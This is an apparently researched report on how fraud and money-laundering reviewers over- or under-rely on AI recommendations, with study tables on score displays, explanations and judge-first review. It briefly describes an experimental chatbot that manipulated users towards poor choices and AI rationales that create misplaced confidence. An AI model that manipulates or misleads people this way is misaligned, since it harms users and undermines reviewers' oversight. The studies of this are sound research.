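Sometimes the right response to an alert is to admit that the evidence doesn't settle it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI advice makes people less willing to do this. Across the experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not improve accuracy.

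The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the paid conditions, they earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | No AI | With AI | No AI, paid for accuracy | With AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
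| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, as a recommendation often does in a review queue, and the effect was just as strong. Among people not paid for accuracy in experiments 2 to 4, those with AI access answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% of those without it. In experiment 2, AI access also raised the average confidence of people not paid for accuracy from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

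Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In experiment 3, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. In experiment 4, that share rose from 7% to 14%. But paid participants without AI still did much better, answering 27% correctly in both experiments. The payments were tiny, so larger consequences might do more. Older research also found that accountability reduces errors of commission.

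These experiments don't show that people behave this way when the AI is usually right. As described, the procedure didn't tell participants how often the AI erred, so many may have reasonably assumed that it knew the answer. To someone who believes an AI is 80% accurate, answering seems a better bet than declining, so their mistake is trusting the AI too much.

Escalation is the closest thing to "I don't know" in a review queue, and the same mistake can make it seem unnecessary too. For the merchant's $100 order, approving and declining both cost about $63 on average when the chance of fraud is 21%, so an escalation that settles the matter is worth up to $63. If a confident recommendation to approve lowers the reviewer's estimate to 5%, approving seems to cost only $15 (5% of $300), and a $20 escalation no longer seems worth it. If the true chance is still 21%, the reviewer has skipped a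 $20 check worth up to $63.

Unlike declining a quiz question, escalating an alert usually settles the matter and takes up a colleague's time, so a firm can't assume its escalations will fall as sharply as the figures in the table. It can compare escalation rates for similar alerts with and without a recommendation, and check whether the escalations that disappeared were needed.

### Rejecting good recommendations

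People also discount good advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's, even when moving further would have made them more accurate. Studies of this kind usually ask for the person's own estimate first. The film questions were so obscure that many participants probably had no answer of their own, which may explain part of the difference.

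Dell'Acqua's recruiters relied on the AI both too much and too little. Based on a rough estimate from the published averages, recruiters using the AI that was 85% accurate accepted about seven of the 15 wrong recommendations in every 100 and rejected about 18 of the 85 right ones. Under-reliance therefore apparently caused more than twice as many errors as over-reliance. Even recruiters whose AI was always right overrode it 15% of the time. Those with more recruiting experience gained less from it, probably because they trusted their own judgment more.

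Collins concludes that the recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate should have done nothing, since their overrides lowered accuracy to 74%. His case is strong for a simple prediction task with a stable, well-tested AI, but weaker for money laundering, where the bank doesn't know the AI's miss rate and criminals change their methods.

Over-reliance is more likely when reviewers have no view of their own, have too much work, find checking difficult or believe the AI is very accurate. Under-reliance is more likely when they are confident in their own decision or have seen the AI fail. Romeo and Conti note that an AI's first failure can be especially damaging to trust. Quotas and fear of blame also affect which error a reviewer risks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used novices, so it is uncertain how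 well experience protects professionals from these errors.

The same reviewer can over-rely on one kind of recommendation and under-rely on another. In the invented queue, more than 99% of the recommendations to close are right, compared with only 450 of the 950 recommendations to escalate (47%). A reviewer who learns from these results will trust "close" and doubt "escalate". Both habits let suspicious cases through, so a manager learns little from a reviewer's average level of trust in the AI.

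### Why training and warnings may not be enough

Warning reviewers that the AI makes mistakes is a firm's cheapest response, but it may not be enough. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study knew their AI's accuracy rate and practised with it on eight applications, learning after each one whether they had decided correctly. Those whose AI was 85% accurate still seem to have accepted about half of its wrong recommendations.

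Professional training doesn't stop people from missing targets more often when they are rare. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. In a later study, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased detection, and that they also increased false alarms.

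Reminders have also had limited success. In the third film experiment, people who stood to lose money saw the payment rule beside every question, yet those with AI access declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for those without it. They were reminded about the money but not warned about the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how language models fail would work better.

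Reviewers also can't learn from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. Suppose it leads them to investigate a random 10% of the 9,050 alerts that the AI proposes to close. Those 905 extra investigations will include about five of the 50 suspicious cases. A warning about a specific weakness, such as poor results on newly opened business accounts, could direct the same effort much better, but the firm would first have to discover that weakness.

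## What the reviewer is shown: data, scores and explanations

A well-designed screen might help reviewers spot wrong recommendations more than a general warning does. The screen can show the raw data, the AI's risk score, an explanation of the score, or some combination. Two experiments, both with the same three professional fraud reviewers, compared these displays using real payments from the large online merchant whose card screening was described earlier. The merchant used the model in 2019, so the technology is dated, but the results remain some of the most direct evidence on how a score changes financial reviewers' decisions.

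### The first experiment: half the payments fraudulent

Jesus and colleagues selected 1,300 payments from November 2019, all in the review band, so that half were fraudulent. Reviewers could approve or decline each payment but not escalate it. They worked first with the payment data alone, then with the score added, and finally with an explanation added as well.

Three common methods, called LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, produced the explanations. Each estimates how much every fact about a payment raised or lowered its score. The screen listed the six most influential facts in plain words, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it.

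| Display | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

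The score made reviewers a quarter faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about that of a coin toss. The samples were small, however. The drop amounts to about 22 payments in 200, with a p-value of 0.08, which meets the 10% threshold the researchers had chosen but not the more usual 5%. Accuracy was higher with explanations than with the score alone, but that difference could be due to chance.

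The reviewers also disagreed more once they saw the score. On payments that all three reviewed, pairs of reviewers gave the same answer 77% of the time with data alone and 63% with the score. If everyone had followed the score, agreement should have risen. Jesus and colleagues suspect the shared set was too small to give a reliable result.

### The second experiment: the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. They kept the queue's actual fraud rate of 15%, let reviewers escalate, and used 500 payments for each display. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing facts chosen at random and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the card number.

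They judged decisions mainly by percent dollar regret, which is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced. With the merchant's error costs from earlier, the formula is:

Percent dollar regret = 100 × (3 × value of approved frauds + 0.8 × value of declined legitimate orders) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate orders).

The 4 represents the order itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Suppose reviewers receive 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in $34,000 (85 × $400). A reviewer who approves everything loses $4,500 (15 × $300), a regret of 13.2%. A reviewer who declines everything loses $6,800 (85 × $80), a regret of 20%.

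Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that escalation always led to the right decision but took an extra 600 seconds.

| Display | Percent dollar regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Escalated | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s |
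| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s |
| With random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

This time the score raised accuracy (p = 0.03). Almost all of the gain came from declining fewer legitimate orders, while the share of fraud caught barely changed. Wrongly declining an order costs less than missing fraud, so the financial benefit was small. In the example of 100 orders, reviewers would wrongly decline about six fewer, saving roughly $460 out of $34,000. Measured regret fell by 0.6 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried other plausible costs and found no significant difference between displays with any of them.

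Reviewers were much faster with the score, mostly because they escalated less. The published times were 79 seconds with data alone and 51 with the score. If these include the 600 seconds added for each escalation, as the method implies, escalations account for about 35 of the 79 seconds and 13 of the 51. The remaining time was about 44 seconds with data alone and 38 with the score, so fewer escalations saved about 22 of the 28 seconds, and faster decisions on the payments saved only about six.

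Reviewers were slower with an explanation than with the score alone, significantly so for TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and their decisions were no better. Fake explanations made of random facts worked about as well as genuine ones, so the content of the genuine ones seems to have contributed little. This comparison slightly favours the fake explanations, because reviewers saw them last, after more practice at ignoring explanations that didn't help.

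The experiment gives stronger evidence against a large benefit from explanations than against harm. Reviewers saw only about 75 fraudulent payments with each display. They caught roughly 37 with the score alone and 29 with LIME. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to the merchant if it were real.

Reviewers nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of their decision 12% of the time with data alone, 24% with the score and 36% with LIME. They recognised that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information lower than they had with data alone, but this made little difference to their results. A firm that chooses a display by asking reviewers which they like could easily pick one that makes them more confident without improving their results.

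### Why the results conflict

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases, but the different fraud rates don't explain the conflict, which remains when each experiment's results are recalculated at the other's fraud rate. At a 15% fraud rate, the error rates from the first experiment imply an accuracy of 77% with data alone and 72% with the score. At a 50% rate, the error rates from the second imply 65% with data alone and 69% with the score. The reviewers must therefore have made different decisions, whether by chance or because of the setting.

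The artificial mix may also have made the score misleading. A payment that has a 15% chance of being fraudulent in the ordinary queue has a 50% chance in a sample with so many added frauds. A reviewer who interpreted the score as usual would approve too many fraudulent payments. This could explain why the share of fraud caught fell from 36% to 25%, but it doesn't explain why reviewers also declined slightly more legitimate payments.

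Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that reviewers' expectations also mattered, since people used to mostly legitimate cases may do badly when half are fraudulent. In the first experiment, reviewers approved about three-quarters of the payments they saw with the score. In the second, they could also escalate cases and had more practice with the displays. Because all these factors changed together, we can't tell which one mattered, and with samples of 200, chance is also a plausible explanation.

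The second experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and closer to the real job. But it involved only three people, who saw the displays in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the improvement after the first stage.

### The missing test: cases where the score was wrong

Neither experiment shows whether reviewers caught the model's mistakes. The average results could hide a serious loss of independence. Suppose the score points the right way for 400 of 500 payments and the wrong way for 100:

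| | Accuracy without the score | Accuracy with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 payments where the score is right | 80% | 92% |
| 100 payments where the score is wrong | 63% | 43% |
| All 500 payments | 76.6% | 82.2% |

The last row matches the second experiment's results exactly, but the other rows are invented. Many other combinations would give the same averages, including some in which the score did no harm.

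Separating these cases is awkward because a score in the review band doesn't propose a decision. The researchers would have to choose a cut-off, such as the 21% chance of fraud above which declining is cheaper than approving. They could then compare reviewers who saw the score with reviewers who didn't, on fraudulent payments below the cut-off and legitimate ones above it. This comparison is easier for a firm whose AI proposes a decision, if the firm knows the right answers.

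### Newer tests with language models

Reviewers increasingly receive a written case for a decision instead of six coloured facts, but there is still little public evidence on how this affects them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed research on language models in fraud detection and online moderation. Of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation, only three included evidence from human users. Coverage of bank fraud was particularly poor.

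*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few reports from a working bank. It describes a system at OCBC in Singapore that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A statistical model scores each customer, and a language model turns the ten facts that most influenced the score into a short narrative for the reviewer. Reviewers confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. Monthly alerts also rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules rose from roughly 130 to 270 a month.

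These figures are impressive for the scoring model, but they don't show that the narratives improved reviewers' judgment. The new system sent reviewers different alerts, and the bank reports no comparison with reviewers who worked without narratives. The evidence on the narratives is feedback that they took less mental effort than charts of the model's reasoning. The 89% also depends on the reviewers' decisions, so a persuasive but wrong narrative could raise it. Confirmed cases then help to retrain the model, so the model could learn from those mistakes.

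*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's output and justify doing so. It concluded that the agent's coherent rationales created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgment. The paper recommends measuring reliance on an AI's answer separately from reliance on its explanation. A firm could do this by showing some reviewers only the proposed disposition and showing others both it and the draft note.

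*From Text to Trust* (2025) reports a similar comparison outside finance. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether offenders would reoffend, with help from an AI recommendation. Some also received an analysis written by a language model, either all at once or in steps. The analysis did not significantly change accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance in either task.

Security analysts do work more like that of a financial reviewer, sorting through alerts about possible computer intrusions. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with recommendations from a GPT-based template. Each person handled four alerts with each style of explanation:

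| Explanation | Accuracy | Mean time | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

Written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. People did better when they could explore what would change the recommendation, although this took more time and effort. Rajhans suggests written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, which seems to conflict with the finding about novices.

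These results are useful for generating ideas but not for choosing a product. Each accuracy figure comes from only 96 decisions, nobody worked without an explanation, and the results aren't split by whether the recommendation was correct. Rajhans also works for a security software company.

### When explanations help

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make errors easy to find. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this in five studies with 731 online participants, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

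Small mazes are easy to solve, so the highlighted route saved little effort and made no difference to over-reliance. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either. The route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 rows by 50 columns), where solving the puzzle was hard but following a highlighted line was fairly easy.

The same route written out in words ("left, up, right") didn't reduce over-reliance, because participants had to trace it themselves. When the highlighted line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version. In another of the studies, raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance.

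This fits Dell'Acqua's model, in which people check only if it is worth the effort. In the earlier example, where the AI left a 3% chance that an alert was suspicious, a display that reduced the effort of checking from 0.05 to 0.02 would make checking worthwhile. The explanations in the second fraud experiment added effort instead, because reviewers had six more facts to read and still had to go through the same payment data.

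But errors in the maze studies were unusually easy to spot. Every wrong answer came with a route that went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route would discover the mistake. A wrong case note may contain no such obvious error. If the note on the ten cash deposits leaves out the transfer abroad, making the note easier to check would not reveal the transfer.

### Designing the display

To reduce anchoring, the screen could show the evidence first, so that reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's proposal. For the ten deposits of $3,000, the account statement, the customer's occupation and the amount of cash the bank expects from the business could appear at the top, with the proposal lower down or behind a click. Neither fraud experiment tested this layout, and a reviewer in a hurry can still go straight to the proposal unless the system withholds it until they have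 decided.

The AI can still help reviewers find the evidence. After the second fraud experiment, the reviewers suggested using explanations to put the relevant data first on the screen, so that they didn't have to scan all the data on a payment. They also wanted explanations that they could easily check against other data. The full record should stay easy to open, because the AI's choice of what to put first is a kind of recommendation.

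Each claim in a draft note should link to the records behind it. A link that opens the full account statement at the relevant deposit is better than an extract, because the reviewer can see what happened before and after. *Drilling into dashboards* (Morar, Baber and colleagues, 2019) gives some evidence that people will use such links. In its card-fraud task, participants opened additional information even when they didn't need it, and still spent their time efficiently. They also adapted their decisions to the computer's stated confidence, so a firm that displays a confidence figure should first check that it is accurate.

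Links are useful only if they lead to the right evidence. In the synthetic money-laundering tests by Torres and colleagues, only 62% of a language model's citations pointed to a real item when it had no retrieval system, compared with 96% with retrieval and 98% with the full system. Even with the full system, the cited item contained the names and figures in the sentence for only 88% of sentences, so a 20-sentence note would still have two or three sentences that its citations didn't fully support. Software can check amounts and dates before the reviewer sees the note, leaving the reviewer more time to consider whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

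**Evidence against the recommendation.** A note that proposes closing the alert could have a separate section for facts that point towards laundering and for missing information. For the cash deposits, it might list the transfer abroad and the lack of proof that the market stall exists, which gives the reviewer something specific to investigate.

An assistant can also show reviewers the evidence without recommending a decision. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selected relevant information about intrusion alerts and showed the evidence for and against each type of attack, without naming the most likely one. With it, 13 non-experts improved their accuracy by 21.1% and worked 24% faster. The study didn't test the same assistant with a recommendation, so the benefit may have come from selecting useful information rather than from withholding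 the recommendation.

Showing reviewers both sides can also mislead them. Most recommendations to close a case are right, so if the AI must always give three arguments against its recommendation, most of those arguments will be weak and reviewers will learn to skip them. The AI should be able to report that it found no contrary evidence. A firm could test the counterarguments on cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, checking whether they include the decisive fact and whether reviewers who see it change their decision.

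**Hidden scores.** A firm can use a score to decide which cases people review without showing them the score. For a card-fraud queue like the merchant's, the second experiment gives little reason to hide the score in every case. Reviewers caught about the same share of fraud with and without it, and hiding it would mean more escalations and more legitimate customers turned away. For that queue, the evidence best supports showing reviewers the data and the score, without the kind of explanation that the experiment tested.

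The case for hiding the score is stronger in money-laundering review, where the bank rarely learns of its mistakes. There is no comparable experiment with these reviewers, so a bank would have to run its own. It could hide the score and recommendation for a random group of alerts and compare reviewers' decisions on those alerts with their decisions on the rest. Including cases with established answers would help show which display leads to better decisions.

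Removing the score from the screen may not hide it. OCBC's system ranks alerts by predicted probability, so a reviewer who works down such a list can guess the score from an alert's position. Colours, priority labels and the name of the queue can also reveal it. To hide the score, a firm would need to shuffle the alerts and remove these clues.

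## Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A firm can show the recommendation after the reviewer has decided instead of hiding it permanently. This workflow, called judge-first review, prevents the recommendation from influencing what the reviewer looks for, but still lets the reviewer use it to correct a mistake.

### One alert, two decisions

Take the customer with ten cash deposits of $3,000. Suppose the AI proposes to close the alert because the money looks like takings from a market stall, and its draft note leaves out a transfer abroad the next day. Judge-first review would go like this:

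1. The reviewer opens the alert and sees the rule that raised it, the account statement and the customer's profile. The score, the proposal and the draft note stay hidden.
2. The reviewer notices the transfer, chooses "escalate" and enters a confidence of 70%, meaning a 70% chance that escalating is right. The system saves the entry and locks it.
3. The system shows the recommendation to close, along with the draft note.
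4. The reviewer keeps or changes the decision and enters a new confidence. The system saves this as the final disposition, next to the first one.

Psychologists have long used this sequence to study advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) used it in *More Isn't Always Better* with 348 online participants, who predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read advice from one or more AIs, then did both again.

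The second confidence figure matters because a recommendation can affect reviewers' confidence without changing their decision. If the reviewer still escalates but their confidence drops from 70% to 45%, the note has influenced them in a way that the disposition alone would not show.

The AI's draft note has to stay hidden along with its proposed decision, because the note can give the decision away. A note about market stalls, for example, points towards closing the alert even if someone deletes the word "close". Some experimental designs withhold the AI's decision but show its explanation from the start. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the machine's decision.

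### What the log reveals

Suppose a bank runs 200 alerts with known answers through judge-first review, and the only choices are to close or escalate. These numbers are invented:

| Recommendation | First decision | Alerts | Changed after seeing the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 128 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 32 | 20, from wrong to right |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 6, from right to wrong |
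| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The reviewers' first decisions were right 76% of the time and their final ones 83%, so the AI improved accuracy overall. But the reviewers also abandoned six (25%) of the 24 correct decisions that differed from the AI's recommendation. The bank should track that rate separately, because correcting a mistake and abandoning a correct decision may have very different consequences. If the 20 corrections spared harmless customers an escalation and the six reversals let launderers through, the bank may be worse off despite the higher accuracy.

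In money-laundering work, the bank would need seeded cases or blind second review to judge whether a change was good or bad. The log is still useful without them because it records every alert on which the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed.

In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts, the AI recommends closing 9,050, including 50 suspicious ones. The independent reviewer catches 40 of those 50. Suppose the reviewer also wants to escalate 5% of the 9,000 harmless alerts, or 450. The reviewer and the AI then disagree on 490 of the 9,050 alerts. Of those 490, 40 (8%) are suspicious, compared with about 0.6% of all the alerts the AI would close. By sending only the disagreements to a colleague, the bank would recheck about 5% of the AI's recommended closures, and these would include 80% of the suspicious alerts the AI missed. If reviewers saw the recommendation first and went along with it,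 the bank would have no disagreements to recheck.

### Variants

The full sequence requires two decisions on every alert, and firms can choose lighter versions:

| When the recommendation appears | What the firm learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After the first decision, always | How often the AI changes decisions, and in which direction | Takes the most reviewer time |
| On request | Which alerts reviewers wanted help with | Asking can become a habit |
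| After a delay | Little, unless reviewers also record a first decision | Reviewers can simply wait |
| Only if the first decision differs from it | The same disagreements as the full version | Its appearance tells reviewers that the AI thinks they are wrong |
| Never, for a random share of alerts | How reviewers decide without the AI | Does nothing for the other alerts |

Showing AI recommendations only on request may do little to protect independent judgment. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who could choose whether to consult the AI usually did.

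The length of a delay has to suit the length of the review. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, reviewers who had only the payment data spent roughly 44 seconds per payment, not counting escalations, so a 30-second delay would cover most of their reading. A money-laundering alert can take 15 minutes or more, and in 30 seconds the reviewer could read little more than the customer's profile.

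Showing the AI's recommendation only when it differs from the reviewer's decision saves reading time when they agree, which is nearly always. But reviewers would soon learn that a recommendation appears only when the AI disagrees with them. Most recommendations to close are right, so a reviewer who wanted to escalate may give in as soon as one appears. Sending the disagreement to a colleague instead avoids this.

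The random share works as a control group, as it does for hidden scores, and a firm can combine it with any of the other versions.

### Experiments on forcing people to think

Judge-first review is a form of cognitive forcing, which uses steps that interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think before they decide. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for the same purpose.

The best-known experiment with AI is in *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make a first choice before seeing them and then update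 it.

The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient to remove. The first two columns of figures come from the study. The third is a rough calculation from them, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| Help from the AI | When the AI was wrong | All questions | When the AI was right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 42% | 40% |
| Shown immediately | 8% | 56% | 72% |
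| With a forcing step | 27% | 57% | 67% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better on the same questions, so the steps recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by using the AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because participants also rejected slightly more good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

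On these figures, forcing raises accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by about five when the AI is right. It would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 21% of the time. The AI in the invented queue is wrong on 5.5% of alerts, so a bank that copied the experiment exactly could expect slightly lower accuracy. The bank might still benefit, because missing a launderer does more harm than escalating a case unnecessarily. The calculation is too rough to set policy with, but it suggests that a firm should use forcing where errors are frequent or especially harmful.

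Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three steps, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. They don't report separate results for each step. They cite earlier work by Ben Green, the critic of oversight policies, and Yiling Chen, whose tasks included predicting loan defaults. In that work, people made better decisions when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

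Buçinca said in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a Communications of the ACM article, that people disliked the forcing steps, but the ratings in the paper are milder. Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they didn't report significantly less trust in the system or less desire to use it. Only people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, liked and trusted these versions significantly less. Across the whole experiment, people did worst on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system most, which is another reason not to choose a workflow by popularity.

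Riva, quoted in the same article, expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate such friction more than people making routine decisions, who tend to abandon demanding systems. Alert review fits both descriptions, since the stakes are high across the whole queue but clearing the two-hundredth false positive of the week is routine.

**Forcing steps do not always work.** Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) had 373 participants assess the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), three different forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of that bias, particularly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking (low need for cognition).

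Changing the form of the AI's output may work better for this kind of decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read summaries of calls to a crisis hotline and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. Biased recommendations swayed both groups, but a flag that described the risk without recommending an action did not. In a review queue, the equivalent would be to show the reviewer "cash deposits above expected level" instead of "escalate".

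**Forcing people to do more doesn't always help.** Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings in an experiment where 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes pushed them towards a poor choice. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of these pushes. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to type a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that typing made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped. The warning without typing would also be hard for a bank to copy, because it needs a second system to detect when the first is misleading.

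Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and had some of them answer questions about it before they judged the AI's draft. Asking what the plan assumed reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking how the result would change if one step were different worked less well, as did asking both questions, but participants thought the what-if question was more helpful. Participants saw the AI's plan first, so the experiment tests how to question a recommendation, the last step of judge-first review. For the market-stall note, the better prompt would be "What does this note assume about the customer's business?"

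### Does the order of reading matter?

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI summary influences people more when they read it before the evidence than after. The researchers asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants read the product description, then customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews in either order. They rated the product after reading each of the three. The researchers rewrote some summaries to contradict the reviews.

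AI summaries had more influence when people read them before the customer reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either order, and only they could change a first impression. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more, so asking case reviewers whether a draft note influenced them would be a poor way to find out.

This finding supports putting the account statement before the AI's note. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because there is no correct opinion of a dog leash and the study measured only how far opinions moved. Everyone also gave a rating before moving on, so the benefit may come from reading the evidence first, from committing to a view, or from both. A firm that only rearranges the screen gets, at most, the benefit of reading the evidence first.

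### Why the results differ

The most likely reason is that a second look can expose only some errors. In the meal experiment, the AI overlooked an ingredient that anyone who studied the photograph could see. A biased recommendation to call the police may look reasonable in each case, with the bias visible only across many cases. If this explanation is right, judge-first review should work well when the AI's note omits a transfer that is plainly in the statement. It should help much less if the AI systematically overestimates the risk posed by customers from one country, particularly if reviewers do the same.

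Motivation also affects how much people gain from forcing steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research in which people high in need for cognition gained more. The meal experiment's results are less clear. When the AI was wrong, people low in this trait improved almost as much at spotting the ingredient (from 9% to 26%) as people high in it (from 8% to 29%). Only people high in the trait also got significantly better at the full task, which included choosing the replacement.

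The steps also change the reviewer's incentives in different ways. In Dell'Acqua's model, checking is worthwhile only if the chance that an alert is suspicious exceeds the effort of checking. If that effort is 0.03, the chance must be above 3%. In the invented queue, the chance is 5% before the recommendation appears, so reading the file is worthwhile. After a recommendation to close, the chance falls to about 0.6%, and reading is no longer worthwhile. Judge-first review asks the reviewer to read the file while they are still uncertain enough to do it, whereas a question shown after the recommendation comes when they already believe the answer is known.

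Repetition may weaken all of these steps, so the first month's results may not last. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, while a reviewer would face the same step thousands of times a year. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people tune out repeated security warnings. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies found forcing steps made automation bias worse, including through alert fatigue among doctors.

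### The precedent in forensic science

Forensic laboratories have a version of judge-first review called sequential unmasking. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose print had come up in a computer search. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had begun to see details in the bomber's print that were only in Mayfield's. The FBI then required examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

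Krane and colleagues proposed the same order for DNA in 2008. A crime-scene sample may be degraded or contain DNA from several people, which leaves room for interpretation, so the analyst would record what the sample shows before seeing the suspect's profile. In 2015, Dror and colleagues suggested that examiners should also state their confidence at the start. If an examiner had been sure of a finding, the laboratory should limit later changes to it.

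The precedent shows that professionals can work this way on serious cases. It's weaker evidence that this makes them more accurate, since the argument for unmasking relies mainly on experiments in which irrelevant information biased examiners. A bank shouldn't copy its limits on changing a judgment later. An AI's note may contain a relevant fact that the reviewer missed, and the reviewer should be free to act on it, whereas a suspect's fingerprint can't change what is on the crime-scene print.

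### Careless first answers, stubbornness and leaks

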